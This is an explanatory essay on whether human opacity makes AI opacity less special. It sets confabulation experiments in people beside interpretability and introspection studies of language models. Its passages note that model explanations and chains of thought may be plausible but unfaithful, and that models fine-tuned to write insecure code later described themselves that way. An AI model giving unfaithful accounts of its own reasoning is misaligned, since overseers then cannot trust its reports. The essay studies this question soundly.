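# Black boxes in brains and in models: does the opacity of human thought make AI opacity less special?

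## What makes a mind or a model a black box

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Many AI systems fit this description. Programs that sort loan applications or write text have learned to do so from examples, and their makers often cannot say why a particular input led to a particular output. A system is opaque when nobody can trace its behaviour to what produced it in terms a person can follow. People are opaque too. Nobody can read a person's reasons off the brain, and psychologists have collected cases in which people gave incorrect reasons for their own acts. Some researchers hold that people are as opaque as AI systems, so AI systems need be no more transparent than people. This is called the equal opacity argument. Others think that the two kinds of opacity differ in ways that matter.

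Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, gave the example of a bank that turns down a loan in a talk in Sydney in June 2017. Computerworld reported the talk in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*. A clerk or a neural network (the type of program behind most current AI) could make this decision from the same file. In either case, the applicant asks why and is told that there was not enough collateral, meaning property the bank could seize if the borrower stopped paying. Norvig said that this answer might be true, or the decision might have been based on the applicant's skin colour, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

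To know why the application was refused, the applicant would need to find out which changes to the file would have changed the result, and what happened between the file and the refusal. For the clerk, what happened was a series of events in a brain that nobody recorded, while for the network it was arithmetic, and a computer can store every step. This gives the network a real advantage, though a smaller one than one would expect.

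### Why having every number is not an explanation

A neural network chains together many simple sums. A toy network for loan decisions could have two inputs, collateral and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies collateral by 2 and debt by −1, adds the results, and refuses the loan if the total is below zero. An applicant with collateral of 0.2 and debt of 0.7 gets 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the network refuses the loan. The 2 and the −1 are weights, which are the same for every applicant. The −0.3 is an activation, which the network computes anew for each applicant. Real networks run thousands of these sums side by side and feed the results into another layer of sums, and then another. Between layers, they usually apply an extra step, such as turning negative results into zero, so an input that matters a lot for one applicant can make no difference for another.

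A training program, not a person, sets the weights of a real network. The weights start out random. The program runs an old loan application through the network, compares the score with the right answer (such as whether the borrower repaid), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next application. David Bau, who studies the insides of AI systems, told the magazine Persuasion that the process strengthens connections when the answer is right and weakens them when it is wrong, billions of times. The trained network performs well, but how it does so inside is, in his word, a mystery.

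If the toy network's collateral input rises to 0.4, the total becomes 0.1 and the loan is approved. "Too little collateral" was therefore a correct explanation, and anyone can see this from the two weights. Reading the weights this way stops working as networks grow. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a look inside a modern system reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers". For the brain, the decision scientist Cassie Kozyrkov gives a figure of a hundred billion neurons in *Let's talk about interpretability, transparency, explainability, and the trust headache*. The two counts measure different things, because a weight is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron, and one neuron has many connections. But both systems are too large for anyone to inspect item by item.

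Besides their size, neural networks are hard to interpret because a single neuron often doesn't stand for a single concept. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons in their language models that did, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. In what researchers call superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. Anthropic's team learned to identify these combinations, which they call features, and found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. So someone with the complete list of weights could calculate the network's output for any applicant without knowing how the calculation relates to debt, collateral or postcode.

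### Where opacity comes from

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy, which disclosure would remove. A bank may keep its neural network a trade secret, and a clerk may know that he disliked an applicant's accent but not say so.

Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle. Most applicants could not interpret a table of weights or a brain scan without a specialist, and specialists cannot fully interpret them either. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on the problem, as saying in 2024 that it is "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". The site belongs to a campaign against building superhuman AI, so it has a motive to collect such remarks, but the heads of AI companies concede the same.

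Brains and large networks are both too large and complex for even specialists to understand, and brains are also hard to get data from. Eric Ho, whose company Goodfire builds tools for looking inside networks, told Sequoia Capital in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that neuroscientists spend much of their time trying to get "any signal whatsoever", while researchers on networks have perfect access to every neuron and weight. Ho called himself "very biased" about how far this access will lead, but he is plainly right that researchers have it, and Amodei makes the same point to neuroscientists he would like to recruit. However, only those who hold the weights have this access, so secrecy is still a source of opacity for customers of a company that keeps its weights private.

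A system can also be ignorant of its own workings. The clerk may believe the collateral story and be wrong. A confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that is not based on what caused it. The loan network cannot confabulate, because it returns only a score; if the applicant gets a reason, somebody or something else composed it. A language model, however, will produce an explanation if a user asks why it gave an answer, and whether that explanation is reliable is an open question. MIT News relays a New York Times report by Peter Coy on researchers who asked AI models to explain their thinking as they worked through problems, and the models were "pretty bad at introspection". A single line in a press digest is weak evidence, and models have done better in other experiments.

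All of these sources of opacity affect both people and AI systems, though self-ignorance arises only in systems that can report on themselves. People and AI systems differ in how far each source can be overcome and by what means.

### Asking, testing and opening up

There are broadly three ways to find out why a system behaved as it did. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes them for language models and matches each with a way of studying people.

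People mostly learn each other's motives by asking, and they can ask a model too. The answer in either case is a self-report. Language models also produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. This looks like a running self-report, but it may or may not match the computation that led to the answer. A self-report counts as introspection only if it relies on access to the speaker's own inner states that an outsider lacks. Plunkett and colleagues use the word in this sense and state that it implies nothing about consciousness. The clerk could be right about his reasons without any inner access, perhaps because he knows, as everyone in the branch does, that banks refuse people with little collateral. The researcher therefore adds an observer control by asking outsiders who saw the same file and the same decision. If they name his reasons as well as he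 does, his answer gives no evidence of inner access.

One can also study a system without opening it, by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. Plunkett and colleagues liken this to a cognitive scientist running behavioural experiments. The bank's auditor gives the clerk and the network the same file with a different postcode and sees whether the answer changes. This is easier with the network, which can take the same file a thousand times with one entry changed and has no memory of the previous version, while the clerk will soon get bored or suspicious. Norvig favoured a looser form of this method, looking at all the decisions across a wide range of cases, which can reveal a bias that no single decision would. This is a good way to catch a biased lender, but it doesn't show whether bias was the reason a particular applicant was refused a loan.

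The remaining way is to look inside the system. For networks this is called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain behaviour by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it. Plunkett and colleagues compare it with recording from single neurons in a brain. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" then triggers Austin. Seeing the features activate in that order would not prove that they cause the answer, since they might merely accompany it. To prove that, researchers need to intervene by changing an input or an internal part and observing how the behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did this when they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, which then brought up the bridge in conversations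 about other things. Amodei compares the procedure to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". Surgeons and neuroscientists can also do that to people, but only rarely and far less precisely.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose the network refuses the applicant a loan and gives the reason "insufficient collateral". The auditor raises the collateral in the file and runs it again, but the network still refuses. She then restores the old figure and changes only the postcode, and the network approves the loan. The reason given was plausible, since any loan officer would have accepted it, but it was not faithful. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the behaviour, which here was the postcode.

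If low collateral and the wrong postcode were each enough to get the application refused, changing either one alone would not reverse the decision, and a hasty auditor would conclude that neither mattered. She also has to change them together. This is easy with two entries but takes substantial research with two hundred that interact.

Some explanation methods can easily produce unfaithful explanations. In his Sydney talk, Norvig imagined training one system to get the answer and another to generate an explanation for it. According to Computerworld's report, researchers at the University of California and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics had already built a similar system for image recognition. The explaining system had access to the recognising system's inner state, but the researchers still warned that its explanations "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning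 process". The lawyers Babic and Cohen (2023) call such after-the-fact methods "insincere-by-design" and think they are often of very little value to policymakers who want transparency. "Insincere" is a harsh word for a program that has no intention to deceive, but the complaint about the design is fair, because one program makes the decision and a different one explains it. Babic and Cohen suggest the alternative of using models simple enough to interpret directly, as the toy network was, though they grant that this can reduce performance.

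### A fact about people and a demand on machines

Norvig doubted the value of explanations because people do no better at explaining themselves. He said psychologists have discovered that "when you ask a human you're not really getting at the decision process", and that people decide first and make up the explanation when someone asks. His comparison of AI systems with people is compatible with Amodei's statement in his essay that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", since Amodei is comparing AI systems with other machines. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists human brain development among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

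Writers tend to conflate two claims. The factual claim is that people are as opaque as AI models. The normative claim is that models therefore need be no more transparent than people. Kozyrkov moves from the first to the second in one sentence, arguing that if you refuse to trust a decision process you don't understand, you should "fire all your human workers", because no one knows how the brain makes decisions. This assumes that the opacity we tolerate in people is also acceptable in machines.

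One can accept the factual claim and still reject that assumption, as the Psychology of Technology Institute does in *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding*. It grants that many human decisions are just as "black boxed" as those of AI, and that many human explanations are fabrications after the fact. But it holds that explainability is paramount when the decision is whom to parole or where to launch a drone strike, because there people must justify themselves to one another. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's project to build the quiz-playing computer Watson, gave a related reason in Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017). He would have to answer for any decision he based on a computer's output, so he wants the rationale in order to criticise it. That reason holds however badly people know themselves. The loan case provides another reason. Forty clerks have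 forty sets of quirks, and an applicant whom one of them turns away may do better with the next. If the bank replaces them all with one network, every applicant at every branch will be subject to the same hidden fault. The bank could sensibly demand more transparency from that network even if it were no more opaque than any one of the clerks.

Even if people turned out to be much more transparent than models, it could still be reasonable not to require models to explain themselves, provided that checks on their decisions protected applicants well enough. Norvig's proposal was closer to this than his reputation suggests. Axios reports him as arguing that computers should not be expected to explain themselves, but Computerworld quotes him as saying that it is "good to have the explanation", along with other checks. The statistician Roger Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, was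 "genuinely amazed" at the report of the talk, but found its claim about people reasonable.

Even the factual claim is less definite than it sounds, since a system can be opaque to one way of explaining it and open to another. In May 2024 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether not understanding AI models was a reason to stop releasing more powerful ones. According to the Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), he replied that nobody understands the interviewer's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, but that we can still ask the interviewer to explain why he thinks something. Altman's reassurance depends on people's explanations being informative, which Norvig denied. Both men compared machines with people to make the opacity of machines seem less of a problem, but their accounts of people contradict each other. Experiments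 are needed to show which of them is closer to the truth, and what they show about asking a system to explain itself may not apply to testing it or examining its internals.

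## People who give reasons they did not act on

Altman and Norvig disagreed about what happens when someone asks a person "why did you do that?". Psychologists have tested this by setting up choices whose causes they knew, or thought they knew, and then asking participants why they chose as they did.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known of these experiments. Interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out on a table, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so if position made no difference, about 13 people should have picked each one. Instead, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position could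 have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people by changing how the garments smelled. They found the same preference for items on the right among 378 people who judged four nightgowns, even though the nightgowns differed from one another. They speculated that shoppers might habitually hold off on the first things they see and favour later ones.

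They also conceded that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. That explanation is less plausible for another of their experiments, since nobody would be embarrassed to admit that a word had prompted an answer. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were expected to say "Tide" more often than those who had not. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these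 reports didn't match the real effects. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the cue could have influenced.

People also cited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed a documentary to 90 students, some of whom heard a power saw in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55% of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

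These results show that a group's explanations left out a cause, but they can't identify any individual whose explanation was wrong. In the word-pair experiment, about 20 out of 100 students who had learned a cue gave the expected answer, and about 10 of those would have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may therefore have been right.

### A card trick with faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons they had not acted on. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one to the participant, who picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the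 experimenter had hidden a card showing the other woman behind each photograph. On those trials, he gave the participant a picture of the woman the participant had rejected and covered the remaining card with his sleeve.

The researchers tested 120 people and dropped two who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the suspicious photographs. Even with these late detections, including those of people who also picked out photographs that nobody had swapped, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked. How alike the two women looked made no difference.

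The interviewers also asked participants who had missed every swap whether they would notice if somebody switched the photographs in an experiment like this one, and 84% said they would.

Some of the explanations were certainly wrong. If a man points to a blonde woman, receives a photograph of a dark-haired one and says he chose her for her dark hair, that cannot have been his reason. Other answers described the woman originally chosen. One participant, holding the photograph of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many answers were too general to match to either face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of those explanations.

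Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate their ordinary explanations, in which case we would need an argument that people report their reasons truthfully. The study's ratings can't settle this, because a true explanation and an invented one may sound equally sure. Norvig saw the same problem for the loan applicant.

The setting made the swaps easier to miss. People don't expect a photograph to change on its way across a table, and the researchers had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them. But people also missed swaps in other versions of the experiment. In three earlier computer versions by the same group, participants detected between 19% and 37% of swaps, and in one of them eye-tracking confirmed that they had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*,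 repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, people missed at least half of the swaps.

The group saw this work as a continuation of the stockings study. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

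### The chicken and the shovel

The participant in the card trick had the real reason at some point. Michael Gazzaniga studied patients who had to explain actions whose cause had never reached the part of the brain that produces speech. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. What a person sees to the left of where they are looking goes first to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people speech depends on the left hemisphere. With the fibres cut, an experimenter can flash a picture to the right hemisphere alone, and the patient cannot name it.

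Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous case in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They showed a teenage patient, P.S., pictures of a chicken claw and a snow scene at the same time. The claw went to his left hemisphere and the snow scene to his right. They then asked him to point to matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which matches the snow. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

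The experimenters knew why P.S.'s left hand had chosen the shovel, because they had shown the snow scene to his right hemisphere. His left hemisphere had information about the claw and, once he looked down, about where his hand was, but none about the snow. He gave an answer that fitted this information rather than saying he didn't know. Gazzaniga thought the left hemisphere does this all the time, in healthy people too, and called it the interpreter. That is a broad claim to base on patients with long histories of epilepsy and unusual surgery. In a healthy brain, the fibres connecting the hemispheres are intact, so information about the snow could have reached the speaking side.

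Researchers have since questioned how completely the operation divides a patient. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view. Critics replied that one hemisphere may pick up clues from what the other makes the body do, or that some signals still pass through pathways the surgeons left alone. The dispute is mostly about whether such patients have one consciousness or two, and the shovel story does not depend on the answer. Pinto's patients still could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides, and P.S. could not have identified the snow just from knowing that something had appeared on the left.

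### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

P.S.'s speaking hemisphere was like a bystander who watches a hand move and works out a likely reason. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that ordinary people do much the same. On their theory, people explain what they did by judging which of the things around them would plausibly cause such an act, rather than by remembering the process that led to it. They base this judgment on ideas about causes that they share with everyone else. Some of these ideas are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes. Others are loose associations, such as the sense that sheerness is a more plausible reason to like stockings than their place on the table.

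Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies were not there. He knows who his enemies are, which an outsider doesn't, but he has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment.

The theory predicts that people will correctly explain their own behavior when the real cause is also the obvious one, and will be wrong when the cause is something nobody would think of. Correct self-reports therefore fit the theory as well as mistaken ones do, so testing it requires an observer control, which compares people's explanations of their own behavior with those given by outside observers.

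Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran such a test. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The versions differed in whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and some readers expected to meet her afterwards. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. The experimenters could calculate each factor's actual influence by comparing ratings across versions. A separate group, who saw no file, answered questions such as how a person's good looks would affect how much they liked her.

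The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A value of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had shaped their rating of the applicant's intelligence, a trait for which everybody knows what ought to count. The outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. These shared mistakes are the best evidence for the theory, because the two groups would be unlikely to make the same errors unless they were drawing on the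 same ideas. Their shared accuracy is weaker evidence, since the readers could have reached the right answers by introspection and the outsiders by guesswork.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should require an observer control before they credit anyone with awareness of a cause. The rule is good, but the experiment behind it is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Each correlation is calculated from only five points, the averages for five factors, so one unusual factor could change it a lot. If a few readers had real insight into their own judgments, the averages would hide it.

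### What the shoppers may have meant

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2017) shows that the same answer in the stockings study could come about in different ways. She imagines three shoppers who pick the rightmost pair and all say they chose it because it was the brightest.

Sylvia chose her pair of stockings because she believes it is the brightest. That belief is false, but she reports her reason correctly. Roberto chose his pair because of its position but doesn't know that, so when the interviewer asks, he confabulates that he chose it for its brightness. He also ends up with a false belief about the stockings. Swati chose because of position too, but she takes "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to defend her choice. She gives a good reason for buying stockings in general and isn't trying to describe what went on in her mind.

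Bortolotti thinks that most of the shoppers were like Roberto, as Nisbett and Wilson assumed, but allows that some may have been like Sylvia or Swati. The results, as Nisbett and Wilson describe them, don't rule this out. An experimenter could begin to tell these shoppers apart by asking people to rate each pair for brightness before they choose, since Sylvia would rate the rightmost pair higher and Roberto would not. Sylvia is a problem for anyone who uses the study to show that people don't know their own reasons, because she did act on the reason she gives, even if it is incomplete. Bortolotti replies that Sylvia's self-knowledge is still limited. She may not realise that the stockings looked brighter to her because of their position, and that she would have believed something else if they had been in a different order.

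Bortolotti defines confabulation as giving a poorly grounded explanation. The explanation can still be true if the speaker had no access to the evidence for it but guessed well. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people reach correct and incorrect explanations in the same way.

A different objection is that the experimenters asked about the wrong cause. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed claims that unconscious factors drive people's choices and found many of them poorly supported. One of their requirements, relevance, is that experimenters ask people about what really influenced them. They argue that the stockings study fails this requirement because position was only correlated with the choices. People may have compared the stockings one after another from left to right, and chosen the last pair because of how they made the comparison.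 A shopper who did this would be telling the truth when she denied that position mattered to her. Nisbett and Wilson first suggested the shopping habit that makes this explanation plausible.

The objection weakens the shoppers' denials as evidence, but it does less to defend the reasons they gave. A shopper who praises the sheerness of one pair among four identical ones is naming a difference that doesn't exist, and if that was why she chose it, her case is the same as Sylvia's. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiments with word pairs and photographs, where the researchers controlled the cause directly. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks's review was right to criticise how researchers measure awareness, but that it understated the evidence for unconscious influences. They also think the mind's structure makes it likely that people can act on information without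 knowing that they are doing so.

The stockings study was still in dispute in December 2025, when *Telling Just What We Know* argued that its readers had confused the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might accurately describe her own deliberation, such as looking at each pair and settling on one, yet have no idea what made her favour the one on the right. On this view, asking her about position tests her knowledge of causes, which introspection was never supposed to supply. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is not much help to the rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what influenced the clerk's decision and won't be satisfied with a description of what deciding felt like.

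### When people can report what they did

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but gave a different account of when to expect them. In their model, people can report what they attended to while it is still in short-term memory. After that they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which takes effort and often fails. If they never attended to something, it isn't in memory, and they can only infer an answer when asked about it. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud while they work or describe a particular attempt immediately afterwards. Long practice makes reports poorer because the steps become automatic and leave little to attend to.

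Ericsson and Simon point out that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, experimenters asked questions that people could not answer from memory. Some asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average, but participants had not compared themselves with the average, so they had nothing to remember. Others asked how people would have reacted under different conditions. Often experimenters asked too late, or included enough background in the question for people to give a sensible answer without searching their memories. People may guess when that is quicker than searching, even if they have the memory. If outsiders gave the same answers as participants, that would then show how participants arrived at their answers, but not what they could have recalled if asked properly.

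Their positive evidence comes from experiments in which people sorted cards by rules they had to discover. In one, participants said on each trial where they would put the card, and they put it there in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people's reasons were consistent with where they had placed the card in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These figures are impressive, but a sorting task encourages people to adopt a rule and follow it, and few choices of stockings, faces or jam work that way. Consistency is also a weaker standard than faithfulness. The man who praises the dark hair of the woman in the photograph he is holding gives a reason consistent with that photograph, even though he chose a different one.

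The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon's model implies that shoppers could not have reported an effect of position that they had never attended to, however soon they were asked. Both accounts support trusting people who recite the steps of a sum they have just done, but being wary when people explain why they liked a job candidate.

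None of these experiments measures how often people get their own reasons wrong. Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Johansson and colleagues used sleight of hand, and Gazzaniga studied patients whose brains had been surgically divided, so an error rate from any of these settings would not apply to ordinary decisions. The experiments do show that a person can be wrong about what caused a choice, feel no doubt about it, and give an explanation that sounds as good as a true one. But in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing homes or films were often accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than informed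 observers.

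## A test of self-knowledge given to people and then to language models

The stockings and photograph experiments relied on causes that people would probably overlook. Morris and colleagues instead let people choose for their own reasons, then inferred those reasons from the choices. In the same year, Plunkett and colleagues trained language models to have randomly chosen preferences, then gave them a similar test.

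### Recovering preferences from choices

Both studies describe a preference as a set of attribute weights, which are numbers for how much each feature of an option counts. These are unrelated to the weights inside a neural network. Suppose a renter compares two flats on size, natural light and quiet, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Her weights are 60 for size, 30 for light and 0 for quiet. She multiplies each of a flat's values by the matching weight, adds up the results and takes the flat with the higher total. When a researcher later asks how much each feature counted, she says 40 for size, 50 for light and 0 for quiet.

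| | Size | Light | Quiet | Total with real weights | Total with reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weight | 60 | 30 | 0 | | |
| Reported weight | 40 | 50 | 0 | | |
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 60 | 46 |
| Flat B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 57 | 65 |

She chooses flat A because it scores 60 and the other flat scores 57. The researcher sees only her choice, which many other sets of weights would also have produced. But the more pairs of flats she chooses between, the fewer sets of weights fit her choices. If she takes the larger flat unless the smaller one is much brighter, and quiet never changes her choice, then size must have the most weight and quiet almost none. A computer program can search for the set of weights that makes her choices most likely.

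The researcher then calculates the correlation between the real and reported weights. Both sets average 30. The real weights differ from that average by 30, 0 and −30, and the reported ones by 10, 20 and −30. Multiplying each real difference by the matching reported one and adding the products gives 300 + 0 + 900 = 1,200. The squared differences add up to 1,800 for the real weights and 1,400 for the reported ones. Dividing 1,200 by the square root of 1,800 × 1,400 gives a correlation of 0.76.

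The correlation is high, but the renter has put light ahead of size, and anyone who relied on her report would expect her to take flat B. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so she would have scored a perfect 1 by reporting weights of 6, 3 and 0.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

In the first study by Morris and colleagues, people recruited online made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which kept them from clicking straight through. A second study generated new pairs of homes for every participant. A third used real films, with ratings for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen at the end of the study. Each study had roughly 240 participants after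 exclusions.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and reported how they had combined the attributes. The renter in the example weighed everything up, but people often take shortcuts. They may decide on one attribute alone, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute without considering by how much. Only 40% of these participants weighed everything up. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody does, so they had probably marked some people wrong for failing to describe a method they never used.

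| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Random guessing would have picked the right method one time in six. So people knew a good deal about which things had mattered to them but rather less about how they had combined those things.

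The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the results. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three of them predicted. Senior faculty were the furthest off, at 0.32. The experts' forecasts were more accurate for the methods, where they expected 36% of people to be right. Many specialists evidently held a view close to Norvig's, that asking people doesn't reveal their decision process, and for this task that view was too pessimistic.

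Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried to predict who would do well from tests of attention and reasoning, experience with homes or films, and questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none of these was reliable. People who claim to know their own minds well may therefore explain their choices no more accurately than people who don't.

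Several features made the task easier. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a correlation of 1, though accuracy stayed high without them (see the table in the results). People were also told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. On Ericsson and Simon's account, attention is what makes a good report possible, and a clerk who processes loan files all day isn't reminded to pay attention in this way.

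The researchers also listed the attributes by name in a table, whereas the influences on most real decisions are not listed. They asked only about those attributes. They shuffled the order of the two options but did not ask participants whether order had swayed them, and order is the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied. The two results are compatible, because people can know how much they cared about the kitchen without knowing that they tend to favour whatever they see last.

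### Observers who saw every choice

To check whether these reports came from introspection, Morris and colleagues added a control group of observers and gave them much more information than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. They paired each observer with one of the original participants and showed the observer all of that person's choices. They also paid the observers for accuracy, which they had not done for the original participants.

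The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). They were also less likely to name the right method. An attentive stranger can thus recover much, but not all, of what a person knows about their own preferences.

The choosers' remaining advantage could come from introspection, but it could also come from other private information. They may remember homes they have rented, or have a theory about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. If so, one would expect people with more renting experience to report their weights more accurately, and observers to do better when their background resembled the chooser's. Neither effect appeared. These checks make the alternative less likely, but age and background are crude stand-ins for a person's beliefs about themselves, and the researchers do not claim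 to have proved introspection. As a stronger test, they suggest changing how people choose in a way nobody would predict and seeing whether their reports change to match.

### Planting preferences in a model

Researchers can easily give a language model a new set of preferences, which is hard to do with a person. They train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want, which is called fine-tuning. Plunkett and colleagues did this to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

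They made up 100 shoppers, named after characters such as Macbeth, who was looking for a flat, and Thor, who was looking for a refrigerator. Each shopper had five attribute weights, drawn at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A formula like the renter's determined each shopper's choices, and the models trained on 50 choices per shopper. The training examples never included the weights.

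The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and estimated their attribute weights from the choices. These estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights used in training, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two flats, and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' earlier choices, so the models could not infer their preferences from those choices as a human observer would.

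| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked about the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models with planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same models after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody had planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody had planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

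The original models serve as a control for common sense. Their reports were almost unrelated to the planted weights. If sensible guesses about what flat-buyers like were enough, these models would have done nearly as well as the ones with planted preferences.

The researchers then trained the models to report more accurately. They showed the models the correct weights for half the shoppers, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The improvement carried over to shoppers who had not appeared in the first round of training, such as Jean Valjean choosing cereal. In these cases the models used whatever preferences they already assumed the shopper would have. This suggests that the training taught something more general than a list of planted numbers. But those preferences probably come from common assumptions that an outsider might share, and the experiment compared the models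 only with their own earlier performance.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without drawing on any information about how it chooses. Jan Betley and colleagues faced the same question in an earlier 2025 experiment that Plunkett and colleagues built on. Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices or insecure code. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or as writing insecure code, although no training example had described them that way.

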